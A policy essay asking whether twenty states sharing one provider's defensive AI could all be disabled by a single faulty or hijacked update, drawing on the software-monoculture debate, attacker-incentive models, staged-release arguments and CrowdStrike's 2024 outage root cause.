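# Can one provider's defensive update disable many states at once?

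## How one provider's defensive update reaches many states

States that do not build advanced AI may come to rely on a foreign company or body for part of their defence against computer attacks or dangerous diseases. That provider builds, hosts or updates the protective system and periodically sends out a defensive update, which is a change to the system's code, detection rules, AI model or settings. Every state that relies on the provider receives the same update, so a fault in one update, or an attacker who gains control of the updates, could reach all of them at once.

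Suppose twenty states use defensive AI from one provider. The system watches the networks of ministries, hospitals, banks and power companies, and disconnects machines that appear to be under attack. One night the provider sends out a bad update that makes the system mistake ordinary traffic for an attack. It disconnects hospitals in all twenty states, and by morning their governments all need help from the same engineers.

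This danger differs from the ordinary risk of bad software because many states can lose their defences at once. Suppose any provider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending out a disabling update on a given night. If twenty states used twenty providers that failed independently, at least one state would lose its defence on about one night in fifty, but the chance of all twenty losing it on the same night would be one in 10^60. If they shared a single provider, all twenty would lose their defence together on about one night in a thousand. The average number of disabled states per night is 0.02 in both cases. Sharing a provider changes that average only if the shared provider is more or less reliable than the twenty would have been, but it makes the losses happen on the same night. Engineers use the term "correlated failure" for failures that occur together more often than they would if they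 were independent.

Few researchers have written about states that share one provider's defensive AI. The closest literature covers software monocultures (populations of computers so alike that one flaw affects most of them) and past failures of ordinary updates. It applies to the twenty states by analogy.

### Why states might accept the arrangement

One provider could come to supply many states with defensive AI through a bargain. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, suggest that states that host leading AI companies could make access to AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. These host states could also promise other states useful technologies to keep them from risky AI development of their own. If the promise is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits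 than by entering an uncertain race. Defensive cyber AI suits this bargain because, as Dennis and colleagues point out, it could stop attacks that would otherwise spread across borders, so the state that shares it also gains some protection.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also lists distributing AI resources as one incentive that could draw in states behind the frontier. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes something closer to a common supplier, a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool resources from member states, acquire or develop AI systems, and distribute them to groups that AI developers serve poorly. Its stated aim is to spread beneficial technology in general, but such a body would be a single provider by design if it took on cyber defence.

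Developers also have reason to restrict who can use a model that finds software flaws, because attackers could use it too. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, coined the term "differential access" in 2025 for a strategy of shifting the balance of cybersecurity toward defence. In its strictest form, a developer gives access only to a few defenders it has vetted, which leaves most states with very few providers to turn to. According to the same Lawfare article, neither Anthropic's narrow access nor OpenAI's broader tiers amount to a concrete strategy for the organisations that need help most. A state short of skilled staff may well want a service that runs automatically, which is the kind of help most exposed to a bad update.

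Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that has planned around shared AI may end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws it, and that the provider could threaten withdrawal to extract concessions. Those acts are deliberate, but a bad update can cause harm even when the provider is trying to help.

Companies already share defensive AI across borders, mostly for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, opened Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its most capable cyber model, Claude Mythos, and in June announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (The Indian Express, *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*). After an interruption that month, Anthropic restored access for some users only with the US government's permission (Moon, 2026,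 *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). In October it folded Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, and it vets members of the least restricted tier together with the US government (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). By December, vetted US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 through a government region of Amazon's cloud (unwire.hk, 2026, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*). OpenAI runs a rival programme, Daybreak. Its users include NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad (OpenAI, *Daybreak for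 Frontline Defenders*). Both companies say that people approve the fixes or keep control of the system's actions, so the automatic shield over twenty states is an extrapolation from these programmes.

### From the provider to the machine

An update begins when programmers change the source code, analysts write a new detection rule or engineers retrain a model. A build system, the machines that turn source code into a program, then produces the finished file. Testers try the file and someone approves it.

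The provider then applies code signing, which adds a digital signature showing that someone with the provider's key approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. The signing machine reduces the file to a short fingerprint and computes the signature from the fingerprint and a secret key. Each customer's machine recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If a single byte has changed, the check fails. But the check doesn't test whether the update works. If a programmer made a mistake or an intruder inserted code into the build system before signing, the file still arrives with a valid signature.

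Next the provider copies the file to servers around the world. The product on each customer's machine looks for new files every few minutes or hours, downloads what it finds, checks the mark, replaces the old version and starts using the new one. The whole path from build to installation is called the update channel. A customer state can usually influence only the last step, where it may be able to delay installation.

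Security companies cannot easily send updates as slowly as most software makers could, because attackers change their programs daily and a late detection rule leaves machines unprotected until it arrives. Updates are therefore frequent, and they install automatically because no ministry has the staff to approve several changes a day on every machine. Many security products also run with very high privilege. Part of the product often runs in the operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory, processor and devices and on which all other programs depend. This lets it detect malicious programs that hide from ordinary software and makes it harder for them to switch it off. However, a fault in the kernel can halt the whole machine, whereas a fault in an ordinary program such as a word processor normally closes only that program.

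Each of these choices is sensible on its own, but together they let a provider change the deepest layer of a great many computers within an hour, without anyone in the customer states approving the change that day.

### Four forms of dependence

A provider could deliver "defensive AI" in several ways, and its power over customers varies greatly with the method. Dennis and colleagues sort access to AI systems by whether users reach them through an application, through a programming interface or by downloading the model. The danger of a bad update depends mainly on where the system runs and who can change it.

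The provider can run its model in-house and hand over only **finished outputs**, chiefly patches (corrections to flawed programs). OpenAI reports that Poland's response team used its models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software, that the team's researchers tested the findings on real systems, and that the manufacturer released fixes, which the team confirmed stopped the attacks it had observed. In this arrangement, the AI provider cannot change anything on a state's machines by itself. A bad patch could break some function or open a new security hole, but the problem would appear first where the patch was installed first, so others would have a chance to delay installing it.

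That protection weakens as the number of patches grows. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 135,000 flaws by October, and that over 9,300 patches had been released. The partners' share of those flaws came from only 33 organisations. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it. Many patches can also affect one shared component. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI prepared fixes for 948 potential issues in the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs a large part of the world's servers. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US think tank IAPS, credits programmes like Glasswing with broad benefits for all defenders because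 the partners' systems are so widely deployed. A faulty patch would reach just as many systems through Microsoft's or Apple's update channel, which many states have already set to install automatically.

**Detection rules** are small files that a security product already on the machine uses to recognize attacks and respond to them. The state consents once, when it installs the product, and from then on the provider decides what every protected machine will block. A poor rule may miss an attack or block a harmless file that the operating system needs. It may also contain data that the product cannot read, which may crash the product and the machine. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a file of this type.

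A **hosted model** runs on the provider's computers, and the state sends it code, logs or questions over the internet. The provider can change the model, its standing instructions, its refusals or its list of permitted users without sending the customer anything, and the change takes effect with the next answer. A faulty update can stop the service or, less obviously, leave it running with worse judgement. The harm depends on what the state has connected to the model. A model that only advises analysts can mislead them, while one with authority to disconnect machines can shut down a hospital's network by mistake. The state cannot return to the last version known to work unless the provider has kept it available.

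India's response team, CERT-In, has been similarly cautious with Mythos. Officials worry about exposing sensitive government data to a model on outside servers that the agency has little direct control over, so they limit the trials to small datasets, The Indian Express reports. CERT-In is also testing other models, said to have 80 to 85 percent of Mythos's capabilities, which would keep it from depending on a single model, according to Aaj Tak's *CERT-In को मिला पावरफुल AI Mythos, सरकारी पोर्टल को मिलेगी फुल सिक्योरिटी*. NATO's agency has also kept its options open. Its head said in OpenAI's announcement of their work that experience with the models would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*.

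**A state can run the model on its own machines.** The provider hands over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the state also controls when to load a new version, the provider can't change anything without the state's consent, and a bad release harms only those who adopt it. But a copy that nobody updates becomes less effective as attackers develop new methods. All twenty states may also hold identical weights, so an attacker who learns how to deceive one copy can deceive the rest, even without an update. And if the package includes an automatic updater, the state is about as exposed to a bad update as a subscriber to detection rules, even though it owns the hardware.

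In biological defence, DNA screening combines a hosted service with a shared set of rules. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins before shipping it. Suppose that the twenty states require their manufacturers to use one screening service. The provider can change the list, or how closely a sequence must match it to raise an alarm, without manufacturers installing anything. Because a public list might guide an attacker, the states may have to accept changes that they cannot inspect. If an update drops a family of viruses by mistake, orders for DNA from those viruses go through and the screening results look normal. If the service stops altogether, the system either blocks every order (fails closed) or lets them all through unchecked (fails open), depending on how it was set up. Blocking orders would hold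 up laboratories that make vaccines and diagnostic tests. Letting them through could expose countries outside the arrangement too, since a pathogen made in one country can spread to others.

### Accident, compromise and catastrophe

A defensive update can cause failures by accident, for example because a rule was untested or a model was badly trained. It can also do so because of a compromise, in which an attacker takes over part of the update channel and uses it. The two may look alike for the first hour. After an accident, the provider can usually send a repair through the same channel. In a compromise, the attacker chooses the timing, perhaps to coincide with a military crisis, and can aim for damage that is hard to undo. Customers then have reason to distrust anything sent through the channel, including supposed repairs.

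States that lose the defence are harmed only if someone attacks before it returns, but a defence that itself does damage harms them even if no one attacks.

| | Loss of the defence | Harm done by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | An update stops the product from recognising a common attack | An update crashes the machines that it should protect |
| **Compromise** | An attacker makes the product ignore one malicious program in all twenty states, then releases that program | An attacker sends out a program that erases disks, signed as an ordinary update |

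CrowdStrike's outage was an accident, whereas NotPetya in 2017 and SolarWinds in 2020 were supply-chain compromises, which are attacks that reach their victims through a supplier's product or update. Neither supplier's product was defensive AI.

An outage is "catastrophic" here, and not only widespread, if many states lose essential services together, such as electricity, water, hospital care, payments or emergency communications, for longer than they can make up by helping one another. A shared provider matters most to that last condition, as an invented example shows. Twenty states each have ten repair crews, and generators, cash and paper records can keep services going for three days. The fault on each machine is the same however many states fail, and repairing one state's essential machines takes a hundred crew-days. If one state fails and the other nineteen each lend it five crews,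 105 crews finish the work in about a day. If all twenty fail, no state has crews to lend, so each needs ten days, but the backups run out after three.

By this standard, an overnight computer outage that technicians fix by noon is not a catastrophe, no matter how many countries it affects. The theft of secrets from twenty governments would be grave, but it would not count as a catastrophe unless the thief went on to shut something down.

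## Three views on relying on one provider

Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is dangerous for most of the world to run the same software. For a long time their main example was Microsoft Windows, but since 2024 it has often been the security company CrowdStrike. None of the works discussed below is about states that share a defensive AI, and some of their arguments apply to the twenty states better than others.

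Some people think depending on a single provider is itself the danger, however good the provider is. Others reply that a weak state is safer with one excellent provider than with a choice of mediocre ones. Still others care less about the number of providers than about how the update channel works.

### Dependence as the danger

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known statement of the monoculture argument. Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, according to a market estimate the report cites, so a flaw in Windows was present in nearly every personal computer. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, published the report but said that the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer's employer, a supplier to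 Microsoft, fired him over the report, according to *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018).

The report distinguishes two ways of surviving a failure, redundancy and diversity. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator. It works well against random faults because the spare is unlikely to break at the same time, but it does almost nothing against a flaw that every copy shares. As evidence, the report cites Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine). They spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws, and a patch for the flaw behind Slammer had existed for six months when the worm struck. Geer and colleagues therefore recommended diversity, much as farmers plant more than one crop. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half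 of the machines in a critical industry or a government, and added that their argument would apply to any entity with similar dominance.

They thought such a cap would remove the monoculture risk. That claim seems too strong, because a provider that kept to the cap could still disable ten of the twenty states in one night.

The worms are also an imperfect guide to updates. According to Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, common products suffer more from malicious programs because attackers prefer them as targets and because an infection spreads faster when the next machine it reaches probably runs the same product. A provider delivers an update directly to every customer, so the update avoids the obstacles that slow a worm as it spreads between machines. In that respect, a shared provider is more dangerous than a shared operating system.

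But a provider is also easier to guard than a billion scattered computers. Geer made a similar point about other targets in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a printed exchange. He divided the threats that matter to a nation into attacks on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar, and failures that cascade from machine to machine. He thought that anyone willing to spend the money could protect the unique assets with several layers of defence and with spares. A shared provider's update channel fits both categories, because it is a single asset that can be guarded and its failure reaches as many machines as a cascade would. His reasoning therefore supports both adding providers and spending heavily to protect the existing one.

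How much diversity a market contains isn't obvious from the number of companies in it. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrow a measure from ecology, the effective number of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the market that product i holds, and D is the number of equally common products that would give the same diversity. For desktop operating systems in June 2013, when Windows had 91.5 percent of the market, Hernandez-Castro and Rossman found a D of 1.386. For the twenty states, D is 1 if one provider serves them all and 5 if five providers serve four states each. If one of the five served sixteen states and the others served one each, D would be only about 2.2. D also depends on which products are counted as different. When Hernandez-Castro and Rossman treated every version of every operating system as unrelated, their desktop figure rose to 3.971, but they thought the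 true value was closer to 1.386 because the versions share millions of lines of code.

In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, Raghavan and Schneier (2024) explain why companies keep building systems that fail all at once. A company that supplies computing infrastructure to other businesses earns more if its software is deeply embedded in their machines and it employs few staff. Spare systems, slow releases and limited access cost money immediately, while the failure they would prevent may be years away and will mostly hurt other people. Customers reason the same way about their own backups. After a failure, the company's share price recovers, regulators impose minor penalties and insurers cover part of the loss.

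This kind of brittleness doesn't require a monopoly. Raghavan and Schneier describe CrowdStrike as a mid-sized company, one of hundreds that each do a small but essential job. They compare this arrangement to a house in which the makers of the drywall, the floor and the light fixtures all need constant access, and any one of them can bring the house down. If a state needed defensive products from five companies, a failure in any one of those products could stop the state's machines. Adding providers helps only if states can keep operating without the one that fails.

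The possibility of an attack strengthens the case against relying on a single provider, because attackers choose their targets, and a provider that protects twenty states is a more valuable target than one that protects four. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) formalize this argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, study financial AI agents that share one underlying AI model. They don't discuss states, and their parameters are illustrative, so their equations show how the quantities relate but cannot predict the size of the danger.

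In simplified notation, the attacker compares two targets. An attack on the shared system harms each of its K users by an amount M, but it costs C and brings an expected penalty P, for instance through prosecution or retaliation. An attack on one ordinary target does harm v at a lower cost c. The attacker gives harm a weight λ. The shared system is the better target when λMK − C − P is greater than λv − c, which means when K exceeds the threshold

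K* = (C + P − c + λv) / (λM)

If M, v and λ are 1, C + P is 12 and c is 2, the threshold is 11, so a provider with twenty states is worth attacking but one with four is not. If the large provider improves its security until C + P reaches 25, the threshold rises to 24 and this attacker leaves it alone. For an attacker with a λ of 10, perhaps a government preparing for war, the threshold is 2 before the improvement and 3.3 after it, so that attacker would target a four-state provider at either level of security. Splitting the market into four-state providers would therefore deter criminals more than it would deter a hostile state, although the hostile state would need five successful break-ins to disable the twenty states it could previously have disabled with one.

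Nagaraj and Lee then let the attacker decide how hard to try. If the attacker's cost rises with the square of the chance of success, the best chance to aim for grows in proportion to the number of users, up to 100 percent. Suppose each state served adds 0.05 percentage points to a provider's yearly chance of compromise. A provider with twenty states then has a 1 percent chance of compromise and an expected loss of 0.2 states a year. A provider with four states has a 0.2 percent chance, and five such providers together lose an expected 0.04 states a year. On these assumptions, splitting the market reduces the average loss as well as the worst one. The reduction in average loss disappears if the large provider is five times as costly to attack as a small one, which is possible, since it has five times as many customers to pay for its security.

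Nagaraj and Lee also distrust the historical record. Most attackers want money and choose easy targets, so most recorded incidents are their work. The worst case depends on a rare attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, and past incidents contain little information about that attacker. A quiet decade at a shared provider would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But the decade would also be quiet if the danger were small, and their argument gives no way to tell whether the danger is small or has just not yet materialized.

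### One strong provider

Diversity costs money, and the states in question have less to spend on security. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture*, pointed out that airlines standardise on one type of aircraft because it is cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. When a defect does ground one airline's fleet, though, its passengers can still travel with other airlines if those fly a different type. Businesses mostly agreed with Aucsmith. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported that, despite the initial hubbub over *CyberInsecurity*, they were betting that diversification would cost more than it returned.

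There may also be too few suppliers to choose from. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used ten operating systems with no common code, a flaw in one would put only about a tenth of its machines at risk, but he added that it would be nearly impossible to find more than three such systems. He thought the warnings about monoculture were accurate but irrelevant. States looking for defensive AI face a similar shortage, since few developers can build the most capable models and some restrict who may use them.

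Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University (the latter is a different person from Bruce Schneier) defended uniformity on grounds of security. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that the conventional belief about monocultures oversimplifies and misleads, and that a monoculture combined with automated diversity is a very sensible defence. The two had already worked through the problem at a workshop in 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to run almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the reasoning, which depends on the kind of attack:

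- A configuration attack exploits a mistake by whoever set the machine up. Uniformity helps here, because experts can prepare one setup with great care and lock it. If twenty states configure their own networks and each has a 90 percent chance of getting everything right, the chance that all twenty do so is only about 12 percent.
- A technology attack exploits a flaw in the software itself. Uniformity makes this worse, since one flaw opens every machine. The proposed remedy is automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges the program in its memory, so that an attack written for one copy fails on the next. The failed attack usually crashes the program, however, which is a poor outcome for a hospital.
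- A trust attack exploits one machine's misplaced trust in another. In this case diversity makes things worse. An attacker can look for the weakest kind of machine in a network, break into it, and use it to reach all those that trust it.

The workshop's members advised proceeding with the uniform desktops because they believed that configuration mistakes were the most common weakness. They had no data to confirm this, and they warned of serious risk if the Air Force did not add automated diversity and better monitoring.

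A state with few security staff probably makes many configuration mistakes, so it could gain a lot from a system that experts elsewhere have set up. But hijacking the provider's updates is a trust attack by Schneider's definition, since the machine installs the file because it trusts the provider. Rearranging a program's memory won't help when the machine has accepted the malicious program as genuine. Workshop participants knew of no add-on defence against trust attacks and recommended redesigning networks so that machines trust one another less. The argument for uniformity is therefore weakest against hijacked updates, which are what worry critics of a single provider.

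Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report but later had doubts about it. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) lists three flaws in its argument. First, computers that run the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs and installed patches, and the Storm worm reached between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down is far safer than two that less skilled staff look after. Third, a little diversity adds very little protection. South American farmers grow hundreds of varieties of potato, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and in his words "two is little better than one". Schneier still considered monoculture dangerous, but he thought protecting the existing infrastructure was more important than diversifying it.

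His first objection doesn't apply well to a shared defence. It relies on computers having different security products, and Aucsmith also cited antivirus software and firewalls as examples of existing diversity. If twenty states give their defence to one provider, they lose some of the variety that reassured both authors. His point about expertise applies much better, since the states want a provider because skilled people are scarce.

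Another advantage of uniformity is that one victim can warn the rest. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose groups of identical programs that monitor themselves for faults and attacks and notify the whole group of anything they find. A provider that serves twenty states can do much the same, though it would spread false alarms just as quickly. If one ministry is attacked in the morning, the provider can have a detection rule in place for the other nineteen countries by the afternoon. With five providers serving four states each, only three other countries would benefit, unless the companies shared what they learned.

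Geer came to treat the question of whether identical computers help or harm security as unsettled. In ACM Queue, he called it both the most valid and the most puzzling argument about monoculture.

### The design of the channel

Raghavan and Schneier say the CrowdStrike update would not have been a major failure if it had gone first to 1 percent of users, then to 10 percent and then to everyone. In this method, called staged release, a provider sends an update to a small group and widens it only if no fault appears. If they are right, the outage was large because every customer received the file at about the same time, and the company could have avoided most of the damage while keeping all its customers.

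Roslyn Layton, writing soon after the outage, also saw benefits in concentrated security products. She favored incremental releases and AI-driven testing as remedies and opposed government intervention. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that market incentives will lead to careful releases, because an executive who weighs those incentives will decide to take the risk. They want regulators to require companies to deliberately break their systems and repair them, and they cite Netflix, whose Chaos Monkey tool causes failures on purpose. Most of the twenty states have no power to regulate a foreign company, but they could demand the same precautions in a contract, and they would have far more bargaining power if they negotiated together.

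A precaution against accidents may not stop an attacker. Geer (2024) wrote in *It Is Time to Act* that accidents and attacks differ crucially in the planning they require. Releasing an update to a small group first will reveal a file that crashes computers, but an attacker can write a program that does nothing until every state has installed it. The update channel therefore also needs barriers that stop one intruder from reaching every state.

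Nagaraj and Lee analyse barriers of this kind. If an operator divides a system into m isolated segments, an attack that begins in one can reach at most 1/m of the system. An attacker who can enter every segment can still reach all of it. They conclude that the number of segments matters less than whether each has its own credentials, identity system and supply chain. One provider could divide the twenty states into five groups of four, each with a separate signing key, build system and approval team. This might protect against an intruder as well as five separate companies would, and perhaps better than five companies that all bought their build software from the same supplier.

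Time also limits what monitoring can do. Nagaraj and Lee consider an instantaneous, irreversible event that arrives at a rate of Λ per year. Its chance of occurring within T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT), no matter how many people monitor the system, because they learn of the event only once it is over. At a rate of 1 percent a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5 percent. Monitoring starts to help when the delay between the command and the irreversible act is longer than people need to notice and react. Banks delay the settlement of payments for this reason, and a state could similarly hold each update for a few hours before installing it. It could also require a person's confirmation before any update erases disks or disconnects a hospital.

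These measures have drawbacks and leave some dangers in place. A state that holds a detection rule for six hours is open during that time to the attack that rule detects. Separate signing keys won't help if the company retrains its model badly and sends the result to all five groups. No channel design protects a customer whose provider goes bankrupt or withdraws the service under orders from its own government. Nagaraj and Lee's analysis is useful for designing a channel, but their policy advice, to limit shared dependence on any single model in advance, favours the critics of relying on one provider.

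### Twenty states with one provider or five

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each provider has a fixed chance every year of sending out an update that disables all its customers, and that providers fail independently. The twenty states can share one provider whose chance is 1 percent, or they can split into groups of four among five providers, each of which may be as reliable as the single provider or less reliable.

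| Arrangement | Expected number of states disabled per year | Chance that all twenty fail in a year | Chance that at least one provider fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider at 1% | 0.2 | 1% | 1% |
| Five providers at 1% each | 0.2 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Five providers at 3% each | 0.6 | about 1 in 41 million | 14.1% |

If one provider serves all twenty states and has a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 states. Five equally good providers serving four states each have the same expected loss, 5 × 4 × 0.01. All twenty states then fail only if all five providers do, which has a chance of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one provider fails rises to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent. Using five equally good providers therefore makes a total failure much rarer and smaller failures more common. If each of the five has a 3 percent chance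 of failing instead, the expected loss triples to 0.6 states.

For any single state, the first two rows are identical, since its own risk is 1 percent in both. Diversity protects the group. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), published in a Johns Hopkins technical journal, compares this to the way immunisation protects a population, and adds that the main aim of diversity is often not to make each piece of software safer. A minister who considers only her own country has no reason to prefer the five providers, and good reason to avoid them if they are worse. The twenty states could each make a sensible choice and all end up with the same company. If that outcome is dangerous, they would need an agreement to avoid it.

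Whether relying on one provider is dangerous depends on how damage grows with the number of states that fail together. Suppose one state failing does damage of 1 and four failing together do damage of 4. The five good providers then cause an expected damage of 0.2 a year, while the single provider causes 0.01 times the damage of all twenty states failing together. The states should prefer five providers if that joint failure is more than twenty times as bad as one state failing, and one provider if it is less. If the five providers each have a 3 percent chance of failing, the joint failure has to be more than sixty times as bad for five to be the better choice.

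A fault that disables twenty states' defences at once could be less than twenty times as bad as one that disables a single state's. Engineers need to diagnose a shared fault only once, and the repair works everywhere, whereas separate incidents at five companies would need five investigations. A hostile government may also have only enough skilled people to exploit a few undefended countries at a time.

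It could also be far more than twenty times as bad, because states that are all in trouble can't help each other. In the earlier example of the repair crews, a failure of all twenty states leaves each without essential services for seven days, or 140 state-days in total. If only four fail, they have 40 crews of their own and borrow 80 from the other sixteen, so they finish the 400 crew-days of work in about 3.3 days. Their backups last three days, so each goes without services for about a third of a day, or 1.3 state-days in total. The expected loss per year is then 1.4 state-days with one provider, 0.07 with five good providers and 0.2 with five poor ones that fail three times as often (ignoring years in which two of them fail together).

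Two providers, each at 1 percent and with ten states, give an expected 0.73 state-days. That is about half the figure for one provider and eleven times the figure for five, so in this example Schneier was largely right about two providers.

The conclusion reverses if repairs take twenty crew-days per state instead of a hundred. Every state can then finish its repairs alone in two days, before its backups run out. Nobody loses essential services under any of the arrangements, so the states might as well choose the provider that causes the fewest incidents.

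The table leaves out the attacks that a good defence would have stopped. Suppose ordinary attacks disable a state with a yearly chance of 1 percent under the strong provider and 5 percent under a mediocre one. That adds an average of 0.2 disabled states a year under the strong provider and 1.0 under the mediocre one, a bigger difference than the one in the table. If ordinary attacks strike at different times, neighbours can help with each of them. A government could reasonably accept or refuse a small chance of a joint failure in return for that much everyday protection.

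The table also assumes that each state has only one provider, so the five-provider arrangement has diversity but no redundancy. A column in Communications of the ACM called diversity combined with redundancy a well-established way to improve reliability, but questioned whether using more non-Windows systems would by itself make anyone less vulnerable. If a state subscribed to two providers, and either could protect it alone, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its defence, because both would have to fail. But if a bad update from either one could crash its machines, the second subscription would raise the chance of a crash from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The case for a second product therefore depends on which of these two failures the state fears more.

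Better channel design can also lower the expected number of disabled states. Suppose the single provider stops nine out of ten bad updates after they have disabled only one state. The chance that all twenty fail drops to 0.1 percent, and the expected number of disabled states drops from 0.2 to 0.029. Dividing the states among five ordinary providers, without the better channel, would have left the expected number at 0.2. With the original repair times, the expected loss would be 0.14 state-days a year, a tenth of the loss with an ordinary single provider and about twice the loss with five good providers.

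### Five questions of fact

People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it. They part on five questions of fact:

1. How bad do accidents get? If providers can usually repair a bad update within hours, a joint failure is a costly nuisance, and one good provider looks attractive. The answer depends on whether machines can recover by themselves or need a technician to visit each one.
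2. What does an attacker gain from a compromised channel? The argument from target value assumes that a break-in at the provider lets the attacker harm every customer. If intruders can use their access against only a few customers before someone notices, the twenty states are less of a prize than their number suggests.
3. Do providers fail independently? The figure of 1 in 10 billion depends entirely on this. If some common cause had even a 0.1 percent chance each year of disabling all five providers, a joint failure would be ten million times as likely as the table shows.
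4. Does staged release work in time? It has to reveal the fault before the update reaches most customers, and it has to do so without leaving them undefended against a new attack for too long.
5. Can states manage without the provider? In the repair-crew example, backups that lasted ten days instead of three would prevent any loss of essential services even if all twenty states failed at once, and the states could then choose a provider on quality alone.

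## Accidental failures: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Two outages show how much damage an accident with a defensive update can cause. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a detection rule that crashed millions of computers, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. In November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, a US company that relays and filters traffic for other organisations' websites, stopped most of the traffic through its network. Engineers restored service the same day. Each company made its mistake while updating a defence that customers around the world shared, though neither was supplying states under the kind of agreement imagined here.

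### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on every protected computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company changes what the sensor does. The first is to release a new version, containing the program code and AI models, to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second is to send out small files of detection rules between releases, sometimes more than once a day. In July 2024 the company did not release these files in stages, and customers who kept an older sensor received them too.

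The file that caused the outage held detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls "behavioral heuristics" and distinguishes from its AI models. The outage is therefore weak evidence about how AI models fail, but better evidence about the fast route that any defensive product needs for urgent changes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mistake that had been in the sensor for almost five months:

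1. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for rules about named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data and which attackers can abuse. The template's definition listed 21 inputs that a rule could examine, but the code that collected the inputs supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. A stress test in March also passed, and four rules that the company sent to customers in March and April worked as intended.
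3. On 19 July CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release compared them with the template's definition. Since the definition listed 21 inputs, both rules passed.
4. When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The code had no check that the list was long enough.
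5. The memory just beyond the list held a value that was not a valid address. The code did check whether the value was empty, but it wasn't, so the code tried to read from that address. This happened inside a kernel driver, and Windows halted.

Crash reports from customers led to the same diagnosis in Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

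CrowdStrike had tested the template several times, but no test put the new kind of rule into a real sensor. The company cites its earlier successful releases as one reason it sent out the July rules, but none of those releases had used the 21st field. Microsoft's certification programme didn't prevent the failure either, because it tests each new sensor with the rule files that exist on that day, and the faulty file came months later. A state that carefully inspects a defensive product before buying it would face the same problem, because the next rule can make the approved code do something nobody has tried.

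Frequent updates also require a very low error rate. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) notes that CrowdStrike's software protects millions of computers and that the company changes it very often. Suppose a provider sends one update a day. To keep its yearly chance of disabling its customers to 1 percent, as in the earlier comparison of one provider with five, it can let through only about one disabling update in 36,500. At one in a thousand, it would disable its customers about once every three years.

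### Why technicians had to repair machines by hand

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Only Windows machines that had version 7.11 or later of its software and were online during that time could receive it. Anthony Cappelletti, an actuary, writes in *CrowdStrike Disruption* (2024) that he returned from a long weekend to find a blue error screen on his work computer, and that he would have avoided this by shutting it down on Thursday evening. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 1:27 a.m. New York time, when many American office computers were presumably off. If it had taken until noon there to find the fault, computers switched on that morning could have crashed too.

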